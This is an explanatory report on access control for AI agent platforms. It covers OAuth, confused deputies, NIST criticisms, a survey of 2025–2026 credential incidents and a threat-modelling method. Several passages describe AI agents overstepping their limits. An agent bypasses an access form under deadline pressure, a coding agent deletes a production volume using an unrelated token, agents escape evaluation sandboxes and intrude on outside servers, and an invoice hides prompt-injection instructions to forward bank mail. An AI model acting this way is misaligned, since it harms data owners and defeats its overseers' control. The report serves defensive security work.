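# Broad permissions and missing identity in AI agent platforms: how to model the threats and constrain what agents can do

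## What agent platforms do, and what access control assumes about its users

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools to reach a goal. The tools may read a mailbox, change a file, query a database or start a server in a cloud account. An agent platform is a service that runs agents, connects them to tools and usually stores the credentials (passwords, keys and tokens) that the tools require. A platform with ten thousand customers may therefore be able to access ten thousand mailboxes.

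Access control, which organisations usually call identity and access management (IAM), determines who may do what in a computer system. Engineers built most of it for employees who log in and for programs that make the same calls every time they run. Agents fit neither group well. The platforms that run them often give them credentials that permit much more than the task requires, and often keep records that don't show which agent acted or for whom.

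### One request, followed through a platform

Suppose Maria, who manages a small office, tells an assistant, "Find last month's supplier invoices in my mail and send the totals to our accountant."

Maria has signed in to the platform, so her message arrives under her session. The platform adds descriptions of the available tools and sends the whole text to a language model. The model returns only text, which names a tool and its inputs, in this case a mailbox search for "invoice" between two dates. The platform reads this output and makes the call, often through an intermediate tool server that wraps the mail service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for that connection. The tool server then sends its own request to the mail provider's API, the interface programs use to access the service, with a credential that opens Maria's mailbox. The platform adds the returned messages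 to the model's context, and the model picks the next step.

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a loop in which the agent may fetch tools and data for the model many times before it returns an answer. The agent can reuse a credential on each pass.

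| Step | Credential presented | What the receiving side can establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maria to the platform | Her login session | Maria, or someone using her session |
| Platform to an outside model provider | The platform's own key | The platform, usually not Maria |
| Platform to the tool server | A token for the tool server | Whichever principal the platform put in the token |
| Tool server to the mail provider | A token or password for Maria's mailbox | That the caller holds a credential for her mailbox |

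The damage happens at the connection in the last row, which is also the least standardised. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, an identity standards body, noted that MCP had not fully settled how a tool server authenticates to the service behind it. Developers often wrote their own solution.

The model doesn't need to receive any of these credentials. Biometric Update's *Delegated identity stack emerges for AI agents to authenticate, act and pay* describes a product in which the password manager 1Password fills in a login page for the model Claude after the user approves with a biometric check. The vendor says the password and one-time code never enter the model's context. This protects them from theft, but Claude still gets access to the logged-in page.

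### The basic terms, and OAuth in one example

A principal is any party that access control can name, such as a user, an agent, or a service. Authentication establishes which principal is making a request, and authorization decides whether that principal may perform the requested action. For example, Maria's login authenticates her, but it does not determine whether the assistant may send mail in her name.

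A token is a piece of data that a service accepts as evidence of permission, in place of a password. Its scope is the kinds of action it permits, such as "read mail" or "send mail". A bearer token works for anyone who presents it, without proof of identity. Least privilege means that a principal should hold only the permissions its work needs.

OAuth is the standard by which a person lets one application use her account at another service without giving it her password. It has four roles:

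- Maria is the resource owner, because the mailbox is hers.
- The assistant is the client, the application that wants access.
- The mail provider's sign-in and consent service is the authorization server.
- The mail API, which holds the messages, is the resource server.

The assistant sends Maria's browser to the authorization server. She signs in there and sees that the assistant is requesting permission to read and send her mail. If she agrees, the authorization server issues the assistant a token with those two scopes. The assistant presents the token to the mail API with each request, and the API checks it before answering. If an MCP tool server sits between the assistant and the API, it acts as a resource server to the assistant and as a client to the mail provider.

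Even when all of this works perfectly, a token with the scope "send mail" permits mail to anyone about anything, not just invoices to an accountant. In their research survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) make the related point that each boundary in a workflow needs its own authorisation decision. In their example, an assistant prepares a report from approved records, passes the draft to another agent for review and sends the result outside the organisation. Permission to read the records does not include permission to transmit them, and using a hosted service to process them is already a disclosure.

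### The confused deputy, and prompt injection

The underlying problem is older than language models. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler on a commercial time-sharing system. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had its own permission to write in a system directory, because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it.

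The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy, meaning a program that one party leads to misuse authority granted by another. The system correctly identified the compiler and applied its permissions, but it could not connect a particular write to the party who had requested it.

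Hardy's user needed a parameter that accepted a file name, but an agent can be misdirected by almost any text it reads. A language model receives its instructions and data as one stream of text, and sometimes follows an instruction in the data. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Suppose one of Maria's invoices contains an instruction in white type for any assistant to forward all messages about bank details to an outside address. If the model follows it, the platform makes the call with Maria's token. The token is valid and has the right scope, so the mail provider sends the messages, even though whoever wrote the invoice never had access to the mailbox.

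Zhou and Zhang state that a sound design must let information influence a decision without letting it grant authority. A retrieved document can supply the facts for a report, and a trusted directory can supply the recipient's address, but neither should authorize an additional disclosure merely because its text has entered the model's context. This separation is fairly natural in conventional distributed systems, which keep control logic apart from untrusted data, but an agent receives the two mixed together.

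Keeping a credential away from the model does not stop a hijacked agent from using it. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends a proxy that attaches credentials at the moment of the call. He adds that a proxy that attaches them to any request the agent makes is itself a confused deputy.

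This can happen without an attacker. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, a developer describes testing an assistant that could file requests for access to company dashboards. When a tester mentioned that the dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the agent skipped the request form within seconds and called the permission endpoint directly. This is one anecdote from one test, but the mechanism is the same as with the invoice. A remark with no authority behind it changed which privileges the agent tried to use.

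### What access control for people assumes

Rules for people's accounts depend on ordinary facts about people, which administrators rarely have to write down.

One assumption of access control is that each account belongs to one person. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* points out that when an agent works through an employee's login, the log may show that her account opened a system, but it will not show whether she did it herself, an agent did it for her, or an agent took an unexpected route to finish its task. The assumption also fails when a single agent in a team's chat channel serves ten people with ten different sets of permissions. South found in 2025 that no popular protocol supported such shared agents.

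A login is also supposed to prove that a person is present, whether it uses a password, a one-time code or a picture puzzle. Agents can now get through many of these checks. Biometric Update's *AI agents change the identity security question* reports that an OpenAI employee posted a video of the model GPT-6 Astra passing all 48 levels of a game modelled on "I'm not a robot" tests, though passing a game is weaker evidence than passing the tests that live sites use. More often, the agent doesn't have to pass a check because a person has already logged in. Maria signs in, starts the agent and goes home, and her session stays active.

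Agents also differ from employees in pace. An employee with too much access usually opens a few records at a time, stops work at night and never tries most of what the account permits. Excess permissions can therefore go unused for years, and a weekly log review may catch a problem in time. A commentary in SC Media contrasts this with agents that run continuously, often as several instances at once, and authenticate to other services in milliseconds. Excess permissions are a much larger risk with agents because they may try every route to a goal before anyone reads the logs.

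Administrators commonly assign permissions by job role, which works because a person's role rarely changes from month to month. A general-purpose agent may summarise contracts in the morning and edit code in the afternoon, and the easy way to support both tasks is to give it both sets of permissions permanently. As administrators repeat this across tasks and users, the platform accumulates credentials. Everything it can do with all of them can be called its aggregated permissions, of which any single task needs only a small part.

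After an incident, investigators can ask an employee what she was trying to do. Her answer may be false, but they can question her against the evidence and hold her responsible. A model can also generate an explanation on request, but that explanation is new text and may not match what led to the action. The user's intent is also harder to recover when an agent is involved. South observes that a button click or a submitted form is a clear, auditable sign of what the user wanted, whereas an agent may have to work from a scanned invoice and a voice command. If the platform kept only the resulting API calls, nobody can later compare them with the request.

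Finally, people give consent once, at the start. This is reasonable when an application has fixed functions and the person approving it can know roughly what they are. But people approve an agent before its plan exists. Zhou and Zhang note that an agent may discover that it needs a resource only after examining intermediate results. They also note that conditions may change between approval and action. For example, a contact may change, or someone may withdraw permission, while a message waits in a queue. If the agent asks again at every turn, people start approving without reading.

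### The five practices that NIST staff criticised

In August 2026, NIST engineers Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo published *Back to the Future*, a post on what organisations were actually doing. They criticise five practices, drawing on public comments on the February concept paper and talks with companies in the field.

The most basic problem is credential sharing. People give agents their own passwords, so the service can no longer tell whether the person or the agent acted. The post calls this especially serious in finance and health care, where organisations must be able to prove who carried out a transaction. It recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the user or system that operates it. This is harder for consumer services, since a shop has little or no control over the agent a customer uses.

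A static credential such as an API key does not prove identity, so anyone who obtains it can call the service. Developers leave these keys in configuration files, notes and logs, and give agents that exist for minutes keys that last for months. According to the SC Media commentary, 29 million secrets were exposed in public GitHub commits in 2025, and leaks of credentials for AI services rose 81% in a year. The figures don't show how many of the secrets were misused. NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens that September, after the August post had cited the draft.

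The third complaint is broad access, which replacing the keys with modern tokens does not fix by itself. Agents given a vague instruction may use unexpected tools or data, and according to the post, they could delete entire datasets or codebases. The post adds that even an agent with strict limits may gain more access than it was given by exploiting a vulnerability or finding an orphaned credential, one that nobody manages any longer.

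Agents that run under a local user account combine several of these faults. When a developer starts a coding agent on her laptop, it can do whatever her account can do, it acts under her name, and it isn't listed in any central register of agents. The post accepts that people will keep working this way. It recommends a sandbox, such as a tightly controlled container, where the agent can run code and commands but has little access to anything outside.

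The last problem is over-reliance on human approval. Attackers have long sent people repeated login prompts until one of them taps "allow", and an agent that prompts its user often will probably create the same habit. MCP also has a feature called elicitation, which lets an agent ask the user for more input. This is useful for clarifying a task, but an agent could also use it to ask for a password. The protocol's documentation includes a warning against requesting sensitive information this way.

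### Old problems made worse, or a new case

Fisher and Galluzzo hold that many of these problems are "the same issues that have plagued identity management systems for decades", made worse by the speed and number of agents. They therefore propose starting with existing standards and extending them. South's white paper claims that agents differ fundamentally from traditional software because they adapt as they go, but still recommends existing OAuth frameworks for simple deployments within one organisation.

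Readers who commented on the NIST post made the objection more strongly. One wrote that permissions control an agent's reach but not what it does within that reach. Another described a run in which every identity is known and every authorization is valid, yet nobody can say whether the run as a whole still serves the purpose the user approved. Some of the commenters sell products built on this argument, which is a reason for caution but doesn't refute it. Opinion in the field leans towards NIST's side. According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, the concept paper drew around 650 emailed responses, and Galluzzo said that more people favour evolving the present standards than want a fresh start.

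The two camps are partly discussing different problems. NIST's case is strong on shared passwords and permanent keys, because the fixes exist and organisations skipped them to move faster. But in its concept paper, NIST asked how to establish least privilege for an agent whose "required actions might not be fully predictable when deployed". Existing practice has no ready answer, because that practice assumes someone can list the required actions beforehand. NIST has since moved some way towards this view. In October 2026 it published ten design tenets for agent identity and, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, acknowledged that current standards and technology do not fully meet all of them.

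Giving each agent an ordinary service account, which is an identity for a program, does not fully solve the problem. A nightly backup job reads one database and writes to one storage area, so an administrator can read its code, list the calls and grant exactly those. Any other call from that account is a sign of trouble. According to Zhou and Zhang, the code in conventional distributed systems fixes which component calls which, whereas an agent works out its path at run time from text that mixes instructions with outside data. For a general-purpose agent to succeed, an administrator must grant enough permissions for every path it might take, and an unusual call no longer proves that anything is wrong. If the same account serves many users, the log also doesn't show which user made the request.

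The approach works where the job is narrow. Thakker would let an agent that sorts support tickets run under its own identity, with permission to read the queue and change only routing and labels. If an agent prepares infrastructure changes at an engineer's request, he wants each call to carry the engineer's identity as well as the agent's, with separate permissions for proposing and applying changes.

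## Recorded failures: what one credential reached, and how fast

Companies and researchers disclosed three kinds of incidents between August 2025 and December 2026. In the first, an outsider used authority that an agent product held for its customers. In the second, an agent misused its own authority without being attacked. In the third, which has been reported many times since August 2026, attackers ran their own agents on stolen credentials.

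People often quote numbers from these cases side by side, which is misleading. "Over 700 organisations" comes from a theft in which no AI attacker is known to have taken part. "Nine seconds" comes from an accident, and "five minutes" from a single attack that began with one leaked secret.

### Outsiders using authority that an agent product held

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, connected it to those companies' accounts at Salesforce, where they keep sales and support records, and stored an OAuth token for each connection. In August 2025 an attacker stole the tokens and spent about ten days exporting records. Google's threat researchers counted over 700 potentially affected organisations.

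Each customer had approved an ordinary integration, and Salesforce received valid tokens with sufficient scope. Salesloft had collected the permissions of 700 companies in one place, so the attacker didn't need to break into each one. The tokens were also bearer tokens, which anyone who holds them can use. Sender-constrained tokens, which also require a private key, would have been much harder to use elsewhere unless the attacker had taken the key too. Drift's language model played no known part in the theft, but the case matters for agent platforms because they store tokens in the same way, often for more services.

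LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that developers use to send requests to models from different companies, so one installation may hold keys for several of them. Attackers published malicious versions of it twice in 2026. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) traces the March attack to Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that LiteLLM's build system installed automatically and that a criminal group had already compromised. Trivy could read the tokens LiteLLM used to publish its releases because they were in the build environment, even though it didn't need them to scan for vulnerabilities.

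The malicious March releases were available for roughly 40 minutes. The security firm Hudson Rock later obtained 153 gigabytes of stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. Another firm, CloudSEK, reached a similar number from a separate dataset. According to Help Net Security, CloudSEK warned that the figure measures exposure, not confirmed breaches.

The second attack, in October, shows how a gateway can end up holding credentials that nobody meant to store there. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), LiteLLM believes an intruder entered its internal gateway, which was reachable from the internet, and took engineers' GitHub tokens from the logs. LiteLLM had observed that the coding agent Claude Code sometimes includes a user's GitHub token in a response, and a gateway that logs whole responses keeps a copy of the token.

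The intruder used one engineer's account to change the release process and start a release, a second engineer's account to approve it, and a third's to delete the records. The approval step ran, but it could only show that someone held the second engineer's token. The malicious version stayed on the main Python package index for an hour and 44 minutes. LiteLLM had not confirmed how the intruder got in, though it suspected a recently patched vulnerability.

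Attackers have also used agents on developers' machines. Microsoft describes malware called s1ngularity, which hijacked locally installed AI command-line tools to search for secrets and leaked about 2,000 secrets and 20,000 files from 225 victims. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, investigated a similar program that prompted a local AI tool to help find GitHub and npm tokens. Such malware may already run with the developer's permissions, so the agent probably improves its searching more than it expands its access.

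### Agents that misused their own authority

Railway hosts other companies' applications. In April 2026 a coding agent working for one of its customers deleted a production volume, the storage that holds a live application's data. The deletion reportedly took nine seconds. The agent used a token that was unrelated to its task and could act on the whole account.

Deleting a volume usually takes a single request, so an engineer who ran the wrong command could also have lost the data in about nine seconds. The agent's part in the failure was using a credential that nobody had given it for this work. Fisher and Galluzzo's warning about orphaned credentials comes close to describing this. A token limited to its original purpose would have prevented the deletion, whatever the model decided to do. A delay before the deletion took effect would at least have given someone time to object.

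Agents have also exceeded their limits in tests. SlashGear's *Google Issues Ominous Warning* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents left a closed cybersecurity evaluation and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UK AI Security Institute later found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber safeguards switched off, attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in some runs.

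An incident at WorkOS, a platform for software developers, is harder to classify. A security researcher was running benchmark tests with an attack agent when the agent escaped its isolated environment and took customer data from an internal WorkOS sales application. WorkOS disclosed the incident and said the contact was unintended. According to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months*, the researcher said they had deleted the data without sharing it further.

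As at Railway, the agent exceeded its assignment without an attacker's prompting, but here anyone could have got in the same way. WorkOS had left the application's interface reachable from the internet, and the interface accepted a predictable credential meant for developers' own machines. Help Net Security adds that nothing limited bulk extraction and that monitoring did not flag it. The account gives no duration. WorkOS admitted that it had been slow to detect the activity. Its investigators were helped by the operator coming forward, which is unusual.

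### Attackers' agents with stolen credentials

Most of the reports from late 2026 concern ARTEX, an open-source tool for penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). A developer published it on GitHub on 26 July 2026. The operator sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps. Attackers adopted it within weeks. The developer closed the project in October, but by then other users had made more than 12,000 copies.

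The best-known timing comes from Microsoft, though it is unclear whether ARTEX was involved. An agent searched public code on GitHub and found a secret that an application used to sign in to Microsoft's cloud. It signed in as that application and, five minutes after starting the search, began taking data from Azure Key Vault, a service for storing passwords, keys and other secrets. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026), written by the secret-scanning vendor GitGuardian, adds that a batch of requests failed because of a version error and that the agent corrected the error about 28 seconds later.

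The secret's effective authority, meaning everything its holder could do with it, was therefore larger than the application's own permissions, because it included whatever the secrets in the vault could open. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) notes that the five-minute figure comes from one observed case and is not an average, and that what such a secret can reach depends on the permissions the organisation gave the application. GitGuardian attributes the case to ARTEX, but Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says Microsoft attributed it only to agentic software in general.

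Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft describes as aligned with the Chinese state, used ARTEX on a larger scale. In one run against Microsoft 365 accounts, it went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). The group also compromised ConnectWise Cloud Backup, whose customers manage other organisations' systems. Reports differ on how far this compromise reached. Help Net Security describes attempted sign-ins to more than 2,250 tenants (separate customer environments in the cloud), while The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* cites the FBI as saying that the compromise gave the group access to that many.

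Google published its own cases on 30 October. In a campaign that overlaps with Storm-0940's, attackers usually took about four hours to get from the first compromised account to deep access, and 15 minutes in the fastest case. The Japanese outlet @IT's *「人間とは明らかに違う」、15分でシステム深部に入り込むARTEX ログで分かる攻撃の特徴と痕跡* reports that an agent generated 27 log events in 23 seconds while checking what a credential permitted in an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account. Elsewhere, an agent listed more than 110,000 entries in a company directory. But some cloud operations failed because the stolen identity lacked permission, and in other cases endpoint protection stopped the attackers from moving to other machines.

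Amazon's report bears most directly on agent platforms. From 3 October to 5 November, its decoy servers, which imitated services for accessing language models, received requests from attackers' agents that contained the agents' working records. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes a campaign in which agents looked for AI applications exposed to the internet, took the API keys stored in them, checked that the keys worked and added them to a shared pool. The agents then used the pooled keys to pay for the language model requests they needed to find more keys.

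According to Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms*, the attackers prioritized gateways that could store keys for several model providers, because compromising one application might give them access to many accounts. Cybernews reports that in one campaign the operators told the agents to grade every stolen credential by whether it worked and what it could reach. Most of the security gaps were basic: default administrator passwords, unfinished installations and configuration files open to the internet. Amazon could not verify every result in the agents' records, and not every target named in them was breached.

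Stolen model keys can be expensive even if they give access to nothing else. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that fraudulent charges for computing and model use exceeded $100,000 in one day for some victims. In the worst cases, total charges reached $1 million before anyone stopped them.

Cloudflare, which runs network and hosting services, investigated an incident that began with an API token from a compromised build environment. The token was valid for the whole account, worked from any IP address and had no rate limit. Investigators saw about 400 requests to copy out databases within an hour. These details come from Columbus Post, a small outlet, which says Cloudflare did not confirm whether any of the requests returned data.

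The cloud security company Sysdig analysed an intrusion that started from AWS credentials in public storage, reached administrator access in eight minutes and spread across 19 principals. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers* describes attackers who used a tool derived from ARTEX to explore AWS accounts with valid stolen credentials. Amazon replied that its services had "operated as designed", which is accurate but not very reassuring, because the design lets anyone who holds a credential use all of its permissions.

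### Later cases, including one that failed

In December, Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine and an agent platform, disclosed that an attacker's agent had spent two weeks in late October and early November trying to obtain cloud and AI-service credentials. The agent sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes, with a peak of more than 200 a second. Whenever it hit one account's limit, it switched to a new account, using more than 40 in all. It never got into internal services or private customer data, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026).

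The company's chief executive said that checking outgoing connections as each was made had blocked every attempt to reach the internal address that issues cloud credentials. Per-account rate limits did much less, because the attacker could create more accounts. Related attacks obtained cloud credentials at two other companies, which The Hacker News does not name. The agent and its speed may have been similar at all three companies, so their defences probably explain much of the difference in outcome.

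Amazon also recorded what an agent did once it had a credential, on a decoy that imitated an MCP server. Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026) reports that the agent found a tool for obtaining cloud credentials and tried the credentials in under ten seconds. It then took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, about one every eight seconds, without a syntax error. Amazon judged with moderate confidence that the attacker was an autonomous agent. The decoy had no real customers behind it, so the test measures the agent's pace and persistence but not how far it would have got on a well-run platform.

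### Testing the claim of compromise at machine speed

Reports like these have encouraged the strong claim that an attacker's agent with a single credential can take over a whole platform before anyone can react. This claim depends on both how fast the attacker works and how much the credential permits, and the evidence for the two is quite different.

How far an attacker can get with a stolen credential depends on its permissions. The cases with the widest documented reach are Salesloft Drift and the March attack on LiteLLM, and the published accounts do not attribute either to AI agents. In both, compromising one product gave the attacker a way to reach thousands of credentials. In Google's cases, by contrast, the agents were fast but stopped where the stolen identity lacked permission. An attacker cannot open a database with a mail token, however fast it works, but it may find a token in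 the mail that does open the database.

Agents make attacks faster, but the published timings are hard to compare. Microsoft's five minutes run from the start of a search to the first theft of data, and Google's 15 minutes run from the first compromised account to deep access. The 40-minute figure is how long a poisoned package was available. None of these figures measures how long an attacker took to take over a platform. Microsoft's figure also excludes the time the secret was public before someone found it. GitGuardian found that more than 64% of the leaked secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026, according to Help Net Security, so even slow attackers had years to use them.

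Storm-0940's run produced up to 2,900 failed sign-ins a minute, a rate conventional automation could already reach without a language model. Agents seem to save time mainly where an attacker used to stop and think, for example to read an error message or decide what to try next. The 28-second correction in Microsoft's case is direct evidence of this.

GitGuardian found a similar pattern in a controlled test that gave an ARTEX build a simulated code repository with nine hidden credentials. The agent found eight of them in every run where it investigated, and it started looking within 6 to 13 seconds even when the prompt had not mentioned credentials. The model then declined to use them, so the test covers only discovery. No published case compares an agent with a skilled human team that has ordinary scripts and the same stolen credential, so it is unknown how much of the five minutes is due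 to AI.

The harm from a stolen credential is limited both by what the credential permits and by what the attacker manages to do before someone revokes it. If Cloudflare's investigators had cut off the token after 15 minutes, and the attacker had worked at the same rate, there would have been about 100 requests instead of 400. A token limited to one database would have protected all the other databases, no matter how late investigators responded.

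Google's findings support a moderate version of the claim. Its researchers wrote that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same", with attackers still getting in through compromised credentials and unpatched systems, and that the new difficulty was speed and scale. Help Net Security reported in early November that the researchers considered current use of these tools unsophisticated but effective.

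People still directed much of the activity. Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* stated in April 2026 that a human was typically still in the loop. The security company CrowdStrike found that a human operator steered the agents at key decision points in a campaign against more than 200 organisations. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reported that Google had investigated a campaign that took thousands of credentials in under six hours. It also reported that, as of September, Google had not seen fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets.

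That last caveat has since weakened. In November, Google reported that attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities "without a human in the loop for the first time", according to Help Net Security. The evidence came from an exposed server whose agents compared software before and after a security patch, then wrote and launched attacks on the flaw it fixed. This removes a person from one stage of an intrusion, but it doesn't show that agents can take one credential and work through a whole platform alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports Google's forecast that sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks will appear within three to six months. Defences that assume a human is directing the attack will probably need revising soon.

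For now, the attacks are noisy. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said in November that such tools "trade stealth for speed", and Help Net Security reports that it warned later tools may be quieter. Noise helps defenders only if a person or an automated system acts on it in time. @IT notes that detecting an attack doesn't necessarily stop it, because a fast attacker may have finished before anyone responds to the alert.

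### What the case reports cannot show

A platform operator cannot use these cases to estimate how likely an incident is. That would require a count of incidents and a count of the platforms or agent runs in which they could have happened, and no public source has either. Companies rarely announce failed attacks, though Perplexity did. Many of the reports also come from firms that sell detection or secret scanning, and this affects which cases they investigate and publish.

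The volume of coverage is also a poor guide. The FBI's November alert summarised 11 earlier reports and described no new incidents, according to Cybernews, so counting it as separate confirmation counts the same cases twice. Totals also change as other outlets repeat them. CrowdStrike confirmed activity after the initial break-in at nine of the organisations in the 200-target campaign it described, whereas The Vanguard USA says the group breached about 140. The difference may come from different definitions of a breach.

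Some broader measurements exist, but they count attempts rather than damage. Infobae reports that Amazon's decoys recorded about 680,000 attempts to exploit known flaws in widely used AI software in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.2 million in the third. Identity and credential abuse made up 10% of the attacks that Microsoft observed on AI workloads in its Azure cloud. The figures don't show whether this small share of attempts caused a large share of the damage. Mandiant concluded that the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 still came from basic human and systemic failures.

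Cases of agents misusing their own authority are probably the most undercounted. There is no attacker to advertise stolen data, and the company may prefer to restore a backup without disclosing the incident. If the agent used an employee's login, the incident can also go uncounted because no record identifies the agent.

The table lists the main cases and the controls each one lacked. Controls marked "Inferred" follow from the facts of the case rather than from an investigator's finding.

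| Case | What the credential reached | Time reported | Missing control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Salesforce records of over 700 organisations | About ten days of exports | Tokens bound to their proper holder; separation between customers' tokens (inferred) |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Release rights, then secrets linked to 2,488 corporate domains | Malicious releases available for about 40 minutes | Release tokens kept away from build tools (inferred) |
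| Railway, April 2026 | A whole hosting account, including a production volume | Nine seconds for the deletion | Token limited to its purpose; delay before irreversible deletion (inferred) |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Release rights through three engineers' accounts | Malicious version on the package index for 1 hour 44 minutes | Tokens kept out of logs; internal gateway closed to the internet (inferred) |
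| WorkOS, disclosed autumn 2026 | Customer data in an internal sales application | Not stated | No predictable credentials; restricted network access; limits on bulk extraction; working alerts |
| Leaked GitHub secret, reported by Microsoft in November 2026 | Data in Azure Key Vault | Five minutes from search to first theft | Secrets kept out of public code; narrow application permissions (inferred) |
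| AI gateways, reported by Amazon in November 2026 | Keys for several model providers | Campaign of about a month | Changed default passwords; completed installations; private configuration files |
| Cloudflare token, reported in November 2026 | Account-wide access; success of the database requests unconfirmed | About 400 requests in an hour | Restriction by address; rate limit; narrower scope (inferred) |
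| AWS credentials, reported by Sysdig | Administrator access and 19 principals | Eight minutes to administrator access | Credentials kept out of public storage; no route from ordinary to administrator rights (inferred) |

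## Mapping what an agent can reach and writing the threat model

A threat model is a written account of what could go wrong in a system and what its owners will do about it. OWASP, a community that publishes free security guidance for software developers, has written one for agents, *Agentic AI* (2025). It starts from four questions: what the team is building, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did enough. On an agent platform, most of the work goes into the first question, because the team can't list the ways to abuse a credential it doesn't know about.

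In working order, the team should:

1. List the agents, with the owner, tools and credentials of each.
2. Draw a graph of principals, credentials and resources.
3. Follow the graph to every resource an agent can reach, including through credentials it can read.
4. Mark the trust boundaries.
5. List the threats.
6. Rank them.
7. Assign a control and an owner to each.

### Listing agents, owners, tools and credentials

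The list needs one line per agent, giving the person responsible for it, the users it acts for and the date it last ran. For each tool, the line should also give the API calls the tool makes and the credential used for each call, with the credential's scopes, expiry date and storage location. Recording the users matters because a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions anyone authorized, as OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out.

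The platform's settings list only the agents that people created there. The mail provider's administration page shows which outside applications employees have connected, and the cloud account lists its service accounts and keys. Coding agents on laptops appear in none of these places, so someone has to ask the developers or search their machines.

A complete list of credentials is only a start. On a maturity scale from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, an organisation at the "Discovered" stage knows which credentials exist but not what they can reach or who owns them.

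Such searches tend to turn up unused credentials. In Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*, Itamar Apelblat, chief executive of Token Security, discusses his company's research on agentic chatbots. The research found that 65.4% of them had never run, although their credentials still worked, and that 51% of the chatbots' external actions used hard-coded credentials (passwords or keys written into the settings) instead of OAuth.

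Apelblat attributes this to the business users who often create these agents. They know about passwords and API keys but not OAuth, and hard-coding a key is the quickest way to get a demonstration working. The key then stays in a tool's settings behind a chat window, and the agent never goes through the normal access review.

Token Security has a commercial interest in alarming figures. *OWASP Top 10 and the Identity-First Security Imperative for Autonomous AI Agents* advertises the company's product, which analyses agents' credentials and reduces their access. A vendor can also measure only organisations that allow it to collect data, and these may differ from others.

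No one without a product to sell seems to have published a comparable count. GitGuardian's finding on how long leaked secrets keep working suggests the same thing, but it covers leaked secrets in general, and GitGuardian sells secret scanning.

The 65.4% is a share of chatbots and the 51% is a share of actions, and neither measures how much data the credentials give access to. An organisation can get a more useful number by comparing the date each of its agents last ran with the status of that agent's tokens.

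### Drawing the authority graph

Some access-control systems already store permissions as a graph. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) describes one whose points are principals and protected objects, and whose labelled lines are relations such as "owner" or "viewer". Suppose Maria belongs to the finance group, the group can view a folder, and the folder contains a document. The system follows these relations from Maria to the document and lets her read it.

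In their notation, Check(u, ℓ, o) is true when u ∈ Users(o, ℓ), meaning that the principal u has the relation ℓ to the object o. A line can also carry a condition, such as allowing an agent to read a mailbox only from inside the company network.

This kind of graph shows what the policy permits. A threat model needs a larger graph, because an agent can also find credentials that nobody meant to give it. The team therefore draws each credential as a separate node, with lines to it from every place where a program could read or use it and lines from it to everything it opens.

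The team can then calculate effective authority step by step. Let S₀ be the sessions, programs and credentials that an attacker controls at the start. Each round adds what the attacker can gain from the things already in the set:

Sₙ₊₁ = Sₙ ∪ {credentials that anything in Sₙ can read or use} ∪ {programs whose code or instructions anything in Sₙ can change}

The calculation stops when a round adds no new credentials. The effective authority of whoever held S₀ is everything that the credentials in the final set can read or change. Credentials can form a loop, as when a key opens a store that contains a token for the place where the key is kept, but the calculation still ends because the platform has a finite number of credentials.

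This is a worst case because it leaves out rate limits, alarms and the chance that an agent never notices a key. That chance is probably small, since the agent in GitGuardian's test reliably found hidden credentials.

### An invented example: 400 employees and one administrator key

A hypothetical company with 400 employees runs an agent platform in its own cloud account. Each employee has one assistant, connected to mail, shared files and the customer database. The platform keeps a token for each connection, so its token store holds 1,200 tokens.

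The assistants can also run short scripts, for instance to turn a spreadsheet into a chart. Each script runs in a container, a walled-off environment on the company's servers. The scripts had to save large files to cloud storage, so an engineer put a cloud administrator key into the settings of every container. All the assistants share this key, which gives them permission to read every database in the account, including the token store, and to use the encryption key that protects the store.

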